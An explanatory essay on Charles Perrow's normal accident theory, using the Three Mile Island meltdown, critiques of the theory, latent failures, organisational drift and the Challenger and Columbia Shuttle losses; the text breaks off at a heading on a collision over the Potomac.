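# Why Complex Systems Can Look Safe for Years and Then Fail Suddenly

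## Three Mile Island and the terms needed to describe it

Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and electricity grids have many parts that depend on one another. Their designers expect some parts to break, so they add alarms, spare pumps and written procedures to keep a single breakdown small. These measures usually work, and such a system can run for years without a serious accident. Occasionally one goes from normal operation to ruin within hours, and investigators find several minor faults, none of which would have done much damage alone.

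In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American organisational theorist Charles Perrow built a theory around accidents of this kind, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He called them system accidents, or normal accidents. They are "normal" because the possibility comes with the system's design, not because they are frequent. Perrow pointed in particular to two features of the design, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, so a change in one part quickly forces changes in others.

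Perrow's theory of how a system can run well for years and then fail in minutes, when no single fault was serious, grew out of one case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It was the most serious accident in the operating history of American commercial nuclear power, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors. Unit 2, the reactor that failed, was new, but the American industry had a long clean record of more than 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

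### The morning of 28 March 1979

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reconstructed the morning's events almost second by second. It drew on data from a temporary recorder that Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had installed during start-up and never removed.

The plant had two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit ran through the reactor core under enough pressure to stay liquid, then passed its heat in the steam generators to the secondary circuit, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. Operators controlled the primary circuit's pressure with the pressurizer, a tank that held water with steam above it. A relief valve on top of the tank was designed to open when the pressure rose too high and close when it dropped. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could stop the flow by closing a second valve, the block valve.

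Shortly before the accident, a crew was clearing a clogged line in a polisher, one of the machines that purify the secondary water. A faulty valve let some water leak into the compressed-air system that operates the polishers' valves, which probably caused those valves to close. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators began to stop.

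The turbine shut down within two seconds. The primary water could no longer lose its heat, so it expanded, the pressure rose about 100 pounds per square inch above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material left over from fission still gave off about 6 per cent of the earlier amount of heat, enough to wreck the core if nothing carried it away.

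Three emergency pumps had meanwhile started to supply the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that they were running. But a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, so no water could get through. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, and he did not see them. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

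The relief valve should have shut again by that point, but it had stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel tracked the electrical signal sent to it, not the valve's actual position. The signal to close had gone out, so the crew thought the valve was closed. Coolant poured out through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

From then on, the pressure in the primary circuit kept falling, which suggested a leak, while the water level in the pressurizer kept rising, which suggested too much water. Both readings were accurate. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid water out of the reactor vessel and up into the pressurizer. The crew had no gauge for the water in the vessel itself, so they judged the core's water level by the level in the pressurizer. The NRC explains that a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal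 operation.

Two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling system, high pressure injection, came on automatically and began pumping in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because a full pressurizer makes the pressure hard to control. So about two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two men at the panel, shut down one injection pump and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that, even with the stuck valve, the core would have escaped damage if the crew had left the injection running.

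The operators had other clues that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below it as the sign of an open valve, and the pipe reached 285°F. But the pipe normally ran at nearly 200°F because one valve or another always leaked a little, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

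After five o'clock the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were now moving steam as well as water. The crew, again following their training, switched them all off to protect them, which ended forced circulation through the core. Someone finally closed the block valve at 6:22. The Commission could not determine whose idea it was. A Babcock & Wilcox representative had asked about the valve on a conference call, and a supervisor arriving for the next shift may also have suggested closing it. The operators did not turn high pressure injection back up for nearly another hour, and during that time as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was uncovered.

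Over half of the core melted. Nobody knew this in 1979, when the Commission cited an estimate that between zero and a few tons of fuel had liquefied. The containment building held. The NRC puts the average extra dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with roughly 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. The Commission expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired.

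### Perrow's four failures

Perrow counts four failures in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, and the crew could easily have handled any one of them on its own. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a commentary on Perrow's book for a university course, lists them:

1. The secondary pumps stopped, probably because of a leak of perhaps a cupful of water in the polisher system.
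2. The valves on the emergency water lines were closed, after maintenance two days earlier.
3. The relief valve stuck open.
4. The indicator light for the relief valve gave the impression that it had closed.

All four were in place within thirteen seconds.

The official record supports much of this. Water had leaked into the polishers' control system at least twice before at Unit 2, and a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at another plant in 1977. The new safety device is presumably the indicator light, although Perrow does not name it in the article. An operator found and opened the closed emergency valves after eight minutes, and the Commission judged that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, except by adding to the confusion. The other three failures therefore caused the physical damage, while the closed valves took up attention that the crew needed elsewhere.

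At a press conference two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox argued that only one piece of equipment, the relief valve, had failed, that the plant had planned ways to deal with this, and that the real cause was operators who did not follow procedures. Perrow (1981), in *Normal accident at three Mile Island*, replied that there had been several equipment failures and a major design error, and that the operators did what at least some experts had recommended months before. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate that followed, quotes his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

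The Commission's findings are consistent with both views. The operators' decisions turned a minor incident into a major one. But their training was deficient, and the written emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that the reactor would be losing coolant while the block valve was open. It is hard to call the throttling a plain mistake when the operators were applying a rule their instructors had drilled into them and relying on readings that Perrow describes as "correct, but misleading".

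Perrow's claim that nobody could have anticipated the combination is weaker. In September 1977 the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the high pressure injection, as the crew at Three Mile Island would eighteen months later. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, gave similar warnings. None of these warnings reached the companies that ran the reactors. The Commission also pointed to the Reactor Safety Study of 1974, a government estimate of accident probabilities. By that study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one within its first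 400 reactor-years.

So a few specialists had foreseen the accident, but the control room crew had not, and their procedures did not cover it. This makes Three Mile Island an awkward founding case for Perrow's theory, because in the purest system accident, as he defines it, no one does anything seriously wrong, whereas here several people had failed to act on a warning. Perrow concedes that the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argues that one would eventually have happened even if it had. He may well be right, but Three Mile Island cannot settle the question, because the plant's regulator and manufacturer had ignored an earlier, similar incident.

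### Faults, failures and safeguards

The case is a good one for fixing vocabulary, because nearly every term has an instance in it.

A *component* is any part that the system depends on to work. Perrow includes the design, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings as well as the equipment, since any of them can go wrong. A *fault* is a defective state of a component, and a *failure* is an event in which a component does not do what it should. The defect in the polisher valve was a fault, and the stopping of the pumps was a failure. The gap in the written procedure was also a fault, but it had no effect until the morning of the accident, when someone needed the missing sentence.

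A defect of that sort, present but harmless until other conditions join it, is called a *latent fault*. The closed emergency valves are the textbook example, though their history is less certain than most retellings suggest. A test crew had shut them on 26 March. The most likely explanations are that nobody reopened them, that somebody did but the operators shut them again by mistake in the first moments of the accident, or that someone closed them from elsewhere in the plant. If the first is right, the plant ran for two days with its emergency water supply cut off, and nobody could have told from its output.

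A *safeguard* is any device, rule or person meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. The safeguards at Three Mile Island included high pressure injection, the block valve, the alarms and the operators. The relief valve was also a safeguard, meant to protect the circuit from excess pressure, but the coolant escaped through it. The rule against letting the pressurizer fill was a sensible precaution, but it led the crew to deprive the core of water.

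An *accident* is an event that does unacceptable harm to people, the environment or the system itself. Three Mile Island counts as one mainly because of the damage to its reactor. A *near miss* is an event that would have been an accident had one more condition been present. Davis-Besse was a near miss because the reactor was not at high power. It was running at 9 per cent, and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

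Perrow distinguishes system accidents from *component failure accidents*, in which one part fails or several fail in an expected sequence. Component failure accidents are far more common, and he regards them as preventable. His standard example is a dam failure. The result can be terrible, but engineers can understand that the dam failed because a part was not strong enough.

### Reliability and safety

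*Reliability* means that parts do what their specification requires, while *safety* means that the system does no unacceptable harm. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other, so a system made of reliable parts is not necessarily safe.

The indicator light at Three Mile Island was reliable. It was designed to show whether the valve had received the signal to close, and it did so correctly on the morning of the accident. Testing it against its specification would have found no fault. The problem was that the crew believed the light showed whether the valve had actually closed.

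*Book Review Normal Accidents* describes a 1980 incident at the North Anna plant in Virginia that shows how a system can be safe without being reliable. A janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker and cut the power to the control rod mechanism. The reactor shut down automatically, and the interruption cost electricity customers several hundred thousand dollars. The plant did poorly as a source of steady power, since a shirt could stop it, but nothing went wrong with safety, because the plant went to its least dangerous state when the control rods lost power.

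The distinction affects how much reassurance people can take from a list of parts that passed inspection. On 28 March the emergency pumps started on time, the injection system started automatically, and the operators did much of what they had been trained to do.

### Two separate questions

The danger was hidden before the accident because the defects had not disrupted the plant's operation. The polishers had leaked before without consequences, and the misleading light made no difference as long as the relief valve responded to its signal. A plant with these defects produces electricity just as well as one without them, so statistics are needed to judge how much its clean record proves.

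The other question is why the accident itself is so abrupt. At Three Mile Island, the four failures came together in thirteen seconds, and in under five minutes the crew made the choice that led to the core's destruction. The destruction itself was slower, and for most of two hours someone could still have saved the reactor by closing the block valve or turning the injection back up.

Davis-Besse shows that these questions need different answers. The crew there misread the pressurizer in the same way, with the same kind of valve involved, but their reactor was producing so little heat that a 20-minute delay did no serious harm.

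## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

A crew that misunderstands its plant can still recover if it has time, as the crew at Davis-Besse did. Perrow therefore distinguished interactive complexity, which makes it hard for operators to understand what is happening, from tight coupling, which leaves them little time to find out. His theory concerns systems that have both.

### What makes a system complex or tightly coupled

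Perrow distinguishes between linear and complex interactions among a system's parts. Most are linear, meaning that one part affects the next in the order the designers intended, or in an unplanned way that is easy to see. For example, if a crane's cable breaks above a boiler, the operator knows what is about to happen. In a complex interaction, one part affects another outside the normal sequence of production, and the operators do not expect the effect, cannot see it or cannot make sense of it in time.

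Hidden Cove's *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow as saying that such links may exist "either by design or not by design". Engineers may have built a link that operators rarely use and have forgotten. At one American reactor, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, service workers opened a faucet to get purified water for cleaning, and radioactive gas came out because other valves on the line were still in the wrong position.

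Perrow gave no scale for measuring complexity. In *Accidents, Normal* he lists eight features, each with its opposite:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts lie far apart |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several others) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
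| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls that affect one another | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding of the process |

Some of these features create links between failures. On the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, described in the book extracts in How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a leak from an oil tank led to a fire in the engine room because the two were near each other, though they had no working connection. The ship scraped a badly charted wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans, and the gash happened to be where the tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and ran past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and caught fire. The crew turned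 water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil.

A common-mode connection is easier to see on a drawing. Many chemical plants save fuel by using waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another. If the heat exchanger between the stages fails, both stages go wrong at once and operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together.

Other features on the list hide existing links. The relief valve's light at Three Mile Island gave indirect information, and Perrow found the same flaw in the American missile warning system. Its equipment continually sent the command posts a test message formatted like a real warning, but with zero as the number of missiles. A 46-cent computer chip failed and changed the zero to a two. Staff at NORAD, the air defence headquarters, knew what they had told the equipment to send but had no monitor showing what it actually sent. They recognised the alarm as false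 within three minutes because neither satellites nor radar had detected a launch.

Interactive complexity has little to do with sophistication. Making fighter aircraft is difficult, but the steps follow one another in a known order. Interactive complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in every system are linear. Perrow guesses that a system especially prone to system accidents may have 90 per cent linear interactions, compared with 99 per cent in others. If he is anywhere near right, the accident-prone system has about ten times the share of complex interactions.

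Coupling concerns time and alternatives. Hidden Cove quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". His list of features is shorter:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Steps must follow one order | Steps can change order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
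| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Some slack in all of these |
| Buffers and backups exist only if designers put them in | Buffers and backups may turn up by luck |
| Substitutes exist only if designers planned them | Substitutes may turn up by luck |

In an emergency, people in a loosely coupled organisation can improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled plant depend mostly on remedies its designers planned in advance. Those operators can still improvise sometimes, as they did at Three Mile Island, where they kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days until the water could circulate without it.

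### Perrow's chart

Because either property can occur without the other, Perrow plotted them against each other and placed industries and organisations on the resulting chart. These are examples from its four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. A dam is just as easy to understand, but nobody can isolate a failed part, so it brings down the parts around it.

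Universities have many unexpected interactions, which Perrow says people there value. These seldom do much harm because another lecturer can stand in for an absent one, administrators can reverse a bad decision, and students can take many of their courses in any order. A nuclear plant also has many unexpected interactions but, like a dam, has little slack. Perrow puts aircraft, chemical plants, space missions and nuclear weapons in the same category.

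A system's position on Perrow's chart of interactive complexity and coupling can change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow flight lanes became technically feasible. Perrow thinks that many systems started out complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them have since become more linear, more loosely coupled, or both. He counts nuclear power plants among the exceptions.

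### The argument that accidents are inevitable

Perrow's case rests on four premises:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so some parts will fail.
2. In a complex system, two or more failures will occasionally interact in a way that no designer, procedure or training course anticipated. The combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
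4. More safeguards cannot remove the danger, because each one adds parts and connections, and so adds complexity.

He concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have a system accident, however hard its staff try to prevent one.

He calls such accidents normal in the sense that dying is normal, though each of us does it only once. They are rare because several things have to go wrong in a particular combination, and catastrophes are rarer still. In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant at Bhopal, in India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. In each case, at least one of the other conditions that had made Bhopal so deadly was missing.

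Perrow argues that safeguards can help cause accidents, and he supports this with cases. At the Fermi reactor near Monroe, Michigan, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet metal, which never appeared on the blueprints. The coolant flow tore one piece loose, which then blocked the coolant and let part of the core melt. On one of the Ranger probes to the moon, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supply before the probe arrived. According to the publisher's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl.

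These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. Perrow grants that the accident rate in civil aviation has fallen. His argument depends only on the claim that no number of added safeguards brings the risk down to zero.

Perrow's word "inevitable" also needs careful reading. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short note on the theory and aviation, objects that a system's characteristics cannot produce an accident by themselves, because an accident is an event and needs another event to trigger it. Perrow's first premise allows for such triggering failures, but he does not say how often the fatal combination will occur. If a plant has one chance in 10,000 of a system accident each year, an accident is certain given endless time. Yet the plant would have to run for about 6,900 years before an accident became as likely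 as not, and it would almost certainly close after 40 years without one. An industry of 400 such plants would average one accident every 25 years. An accident can therefore be inevitable in practice for an industry but very unlikely at each plant.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Designers could escape the second premise if they tested every combination of failures in advance. Counting shows why they cannot. A system with *n* parts contains *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) different sets of *k* parts, where *n*! means *n* multiplied by every whole number below it. A system of 100 parts therefore has:

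- 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs
- 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples
- 3,921,225 sets of four, the number of failures that Perrow counts at Three Mile Island

At one test an hour, day and night, the pairs would take about seven months, the triples 18 years and the sets of four nearly 450 years.

Real plants have far more than 100 parts, and many parts can fail in more than one way, such as a valve that can stick open or shut. If each of 100 parts can fail in two ways, the 161,700 triples become 1,293,600 cases. The state of the plant matters too, since a stuck relief valve did far less harm at Davis-Besse, where the reactor was at low power. Extra safeguards also add combinations, because adding one part to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples.

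The raw count exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because most combinations are harmless. If 100 machines stand in a line and each affects only the next, engineers have 99 neighbouring pairs to examine and can ignore the other 4,851. In a complex system they do not know which pairs they can ignore. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, for example, they would have had little reason to check whether the cargo tank and the engine room could affect each other. Engineers can use their judgement to catch many dangerous combinations, but a system accident comes from one they left out.

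### Who should be in control

If some surprises will always get through, operators have to deal with them, which raises the problem of who should have authority. Perrow thinks tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast, the steps cannot vary, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Everyone else has to follow orders or written procedures at once. But complexity requires that the people closest to the equipment be free to diagnose the problem themselves and disregard the manual, because only they can make sense of several small failures interacting.

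Most systems can be run with just one form of control, central or decentralized. Dam managers can rely on central command, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant needs both forms at the same time, and Perrow reports that "we could not find a way to have both".

Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to choose between central control and operator discretion. The automatic system that turned on the emergency injection and the training that led the operators to reduce it were both set centrally, but only the automatic response was right. A crew with complete freedom might have worked out which to follow, but it would have had only minutes, and on another day it could just as easily override a correct instruction.

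Perrow found that risky systems generally erred towards central control, partly because designers and managers like to keep power. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. Canada's CANDU reactors, he notes, are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American ones but far less efficient. Researchers who study high reliability organisations dispute his pessimism and think some organisations manage to combine central and decentralised control.

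### How well the theory stands up

Perrow's theory no longer dominates safety research. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) describes it as superseded by later approaches but still treats the idea of a normal accident as useful. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins argued that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its ill-defined concepts leave its scope ambiguous. He also argued that it is wrong in some crucial respects and has very limited relevance to policy.

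Perrow agrees that his theory covers few accidents. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year when he wrote. He estimated that 10 per cent of these described accidents and that 5 or 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all minor. He also counts hardly any of the worst disasters as system accidents, although including them could have made this small category important. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) also excludes the Fukushima meltdown and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

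The best reply is that these exclusions keep the theory from explaining every disaster after the fact, and that complexity and coupling can worsen an accident they did not cause. Perrow says something similar about Fukushima, which he describes as "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it". That is plausible, but much more modest than the argument from the four premises, which was about accidents that nobody could have prevented.

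*Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) also disputes the theory's main example, concluding that the accident did not meet Perrow's definition and that management failures readily explain it. The warnings that went astray after Davis-Besse support this conclusion. But *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) cites Hopkins's article as an instance of a "widespread misreading" of Perrow as caring only about technological structures and ignoring social ones.

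Perrow's stronger defence is that investigators find management failures because they look for them after an accident. They blame whatever bad conditions they discover, and nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Shortly before a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, government inspectors declared the plant very safe. After the leak, they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

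This is a good point, but it also counts against Perrow's own decisions about which accidents to exclude from the normal category. In 2012 he used the same phrase about Fukushima, "an accident waiting to happen", to explain why it was not a normal accident. If hindsight makes every plant look badly run, then whether an accident counts as normal depends partly on how thoroughly investigators examined it. The distinction between normal and mismanaged accidents is therefore too unclear to support a firm claim that some accidents could not have been prevented.

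Hopkins's complaint about definitions is also fair. *Book Review Normal Accidents* uses the assembly line as an example of tight coupling, since a breakdown at one station quickly affects the others, but Perrow's chart places it among the loosely coupled systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reproduces a footnote in which Perrow admitted that he may have inferred some systems' positions on the chart from how often they had accidents. If he did, the chart cannot be evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents.

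To test normal accident theory, researchers need to measure interactive complexity and tight coupling independently of the accident record, and a few have tried. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American oil refineries over the years 1993 to 1997, treating the availability of resources as a factor in how tightly coupled each refinery was. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and accidental releases of hazardous substances (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong in about 1 in 100 samples).

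This supports the view that slack matters, though the paper's title implies a broader finding. The study did not isolate system accidents, because an accidental release may come from a single broken part. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions, which is close to Hopkins's view that management is the problem. In the refinery research that Perrow discusses in his 1999 edition, the largest and most complex refineries were also the oldest, at about 70 years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of age.

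### Whether anything could refute it

Silvast and Kelman (2013) concluded in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that apparently no observation could prove Perrow wrong. A clean record does not rule out a later accident, because the combination of failures that would cause it may not have occurred yet. Whether a particular accident counts as a normal accident also depends on how the analyst defines the system. If the system at Three Mile Island was only the reactor and its control room, nobody inside it foresaw what would happen, but some people did if it also included the manufacturer and the regulator.

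Silvast and Kelman still want designers and operators to learn the theory. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true. This defends the theory's usefulness but does not make it testable. Although the theory's claim about single systems is untestable, a claim about groups of systems can be tested. Researchers could score systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records. If the high scorers had no more system accidents than low scorers with similar hazards and similar care, Perrow would be wrong. Leveson and colleagues think existing accident records already count against him, since commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell of his chart and have a remarkably low accident rate.

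In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he does not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, so his forecast came true through a kind of accident that his theory does not cover. Before 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause failures around the world. Repairs beforehand prevented much of the trouble, and the failures that did occur stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He learned this from the outcome, which suggests that coupling is hard to judge in advance.

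According to the theory, if two plants handle the same hazard with the same care, the one with more hidden connections and less slack should have more system accidents. A redesign that separates its parts or gives operators more time should reduce them. A regulator could use this to choose between two reactor designs, but not to decide whether the chosen design was safe enough to build, because the theory gives no date for the next accident and no rate per reactor-year.

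## How hidden faults build up while the record stays clean

Perrow's theory compares designs, so it does not explain how a plant can grow more dangerous from year to year while its design stays the same and it has no accidents. To explain that, other researchers have asked where hidden faults come from and why nobody repairs them.

### What safeguards conceal

Psychologist James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) distinguishes active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error that has an immediate bad effect, usually made by someone at the controls, such as a pilot or train driver. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for years, until it combines with a local trigger. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to commit one. The emergency procedure at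 Three Mile Island, for example, did not mention the loss of coolant. Writing it that way was a latent failure, and the resulting gap was a latent fault.

Reason supported the distinction with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants and assigned them 387 root causes. People had caused at least 92 per cent of these in some way, but operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and designers. The percentages are rough because what counts as a root cause depends on where the analyst stops looking.

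Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body and cause illness only when something else weakens it. The more latent failures a system contains, the more likely it is that some combination of them will meet a trigger that causes an accident. Safeguards make these failures harder to notice. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one. When the working pump fails, the spare starts and output does not change. If nobody inspects the failed pump, the plant keeps running without a spare but looks the same from the control room. Reason concluded that elaborate defences protect a system against single failures but make it opaque to the people who run it.

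Physician Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* makes a stronger claim, that complex systems always contain several flaws and "run as broken systems". They keep working because they have backups and because people work around the defects. The flaws keep changing as staff leave, equipment wears out and repairs introduce new problems. Cook says they can't all be removed because of the cost and because it is hard to see in advance how a particular flaw could contribute to an accident. He gives no data, but the nuclear industry's figures fit his claim, since plants reported 180 significant events without a meltdown.

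Managers also get poor information about safety. Reason pointed out that the results of spending on production are quick and clear, while those of spending on safety are intermittent and often deceptive, because chance plays a large part in whether an accident happens. Marais (2005) wrote in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. A manager who halves the inspection budget sees the saving in this year's accounts but may retire before the added risk becomes apparent.

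### Three safeguards, ten calls a year

A small calculation shows how much risk a clean record can hide. Suppose a plant needs its three safeguards ten times a year, and an accident happens only if all three are out of action at once. If each is out of action 1 per cent of the time, regardless of the state of the others, the chance that all three are out on a given occasion is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Ten occasions a year then give one expected accident in 100,000 years.

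| Time each safeguard is out of action | Chance that all three are out on one call | Expected accidents | Years without an accident | Calls with at least one safeguard out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 99.999% | 3% |
| 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800 years | 99.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 years | 99% | 27% |

If three independent safeguards each become ten times more likely to fail, an accident becomes a thousand times more likely (10 × 10 × 10). Yet about 99 per cent of years would still pass without an accident, and someone who worked at the plant for a decade would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing one.

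As the last column shows, at least one safeguard would be out of action on about 27 calls in 100, compared with 3 before. An organisation that logged every safeguard failure could notice this change within a few years, but one that counted only accidents would almost certainly miss it. Real safeguards often fail together because they share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design error, so the true risk is higher than the table shows.

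### Three accounts of drift

The calculation does not explain why safeguards would get worse. Drift is the gradual move of everyday practice away from the safe design without visible harm, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as working within three limits. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third its work is no longer safe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, and together they push working practices towards the safety limit, even if nobody is careless. People notice a shortage of money or time at once, but they may cross the safety limit without knowing it, because the other safeguards still prevent accidents after one has been weakened.

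The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and in 1996 described a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers see a result that the design does not allow, investigate it, and judge that they can tolerate it. When nothing bad happens, they come to treat that result as normal, and their next discussion is about a slightly worse one. In her account, the engineers documented each step and mostly followed their organisation's procedures. She argued that pressure to launch mattered mainly because it had become part of what they considered a sound decision.

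In April 1994 two American fighters shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisational scholar, called the process behind the accident practical drift. Headquarters writes rules for a whole operation so that each unit can predict what the others will do. Each unit then finds some of the rules awkward and adopts habits that suit its own work better. These habits cause no trouble while the units rarely depend on each other. When they do have to depend on each other, each acts as though the others were still following the written rules.

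The accounts differ in what people know about the deviation. The engineers Vaughan studied knew about it and had reasons for accepting it, while Snook's units knew their own habits but not each other's. In Rasmussen's account, people may know that they are cutting a corner but not how close they are to the limit. The remedies differ too. More money and staff would relieve the pressures Rasmussen described, while Vaughan's engineers needed a limit that stayed the same after a run of good luck. Neither would have helped Snook's units much, because each unit needed to find out what the others actually did.

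### O-rings, foam and 3,000 waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was a backup. The design did not allow for any damage to the seals, but engineers found erosion on one after the shuttle program's second flight, in November 1981. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, and a few months later it waived the requirement for one.

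The damage grew worse. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, with the joints at about 53°F, gas got past some of the main seals. That April, it burned through a main seal in another joint and eroded the backup. In July, NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, but the manager responsible waived it for each later flight. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it, and the air temperature at launch was about 36°F.

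Vaughan's account fits this history well. The backup seal had held when the main one failed, as a safeguard should, and people took each safe shuttle flight as evidence that the joint could tolerate damage.

The Shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing, and the orbiter broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had been coming off for two decades, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Every attempt to fix the problem had failed, and engineers still did not fully understand it. In October 2002 a piece had hit one of the boosters, and managers let the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's, go ahead without a solution.

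The pressures Rasmussen described also affected the Shuttle program. NASA had to keep justifying the Shuttle's budget to other parts of the government, and flying more missions strengthened its case. A faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing. Dulac and colleagues report that before the Columbia accident, NASA gave all Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a section of the International Space Station.

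The Shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including some with a backup. At any time it also had over 3,000 waivers, each of which allowed it to fly before engineers had fully resolved a possible problem. Dulac and colleagues argue that NASA could not have waited for complete understanding before launching something so complicated, though the waivers may still have been drift on a very large scale. The number of waivers also illustrates Cook's point that it is hard to see a flaw's importance in advance, since a reviewer looking for the fault that would destroy the next Shuttle would have had thousands of candidates.

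### The collision over the Potomac

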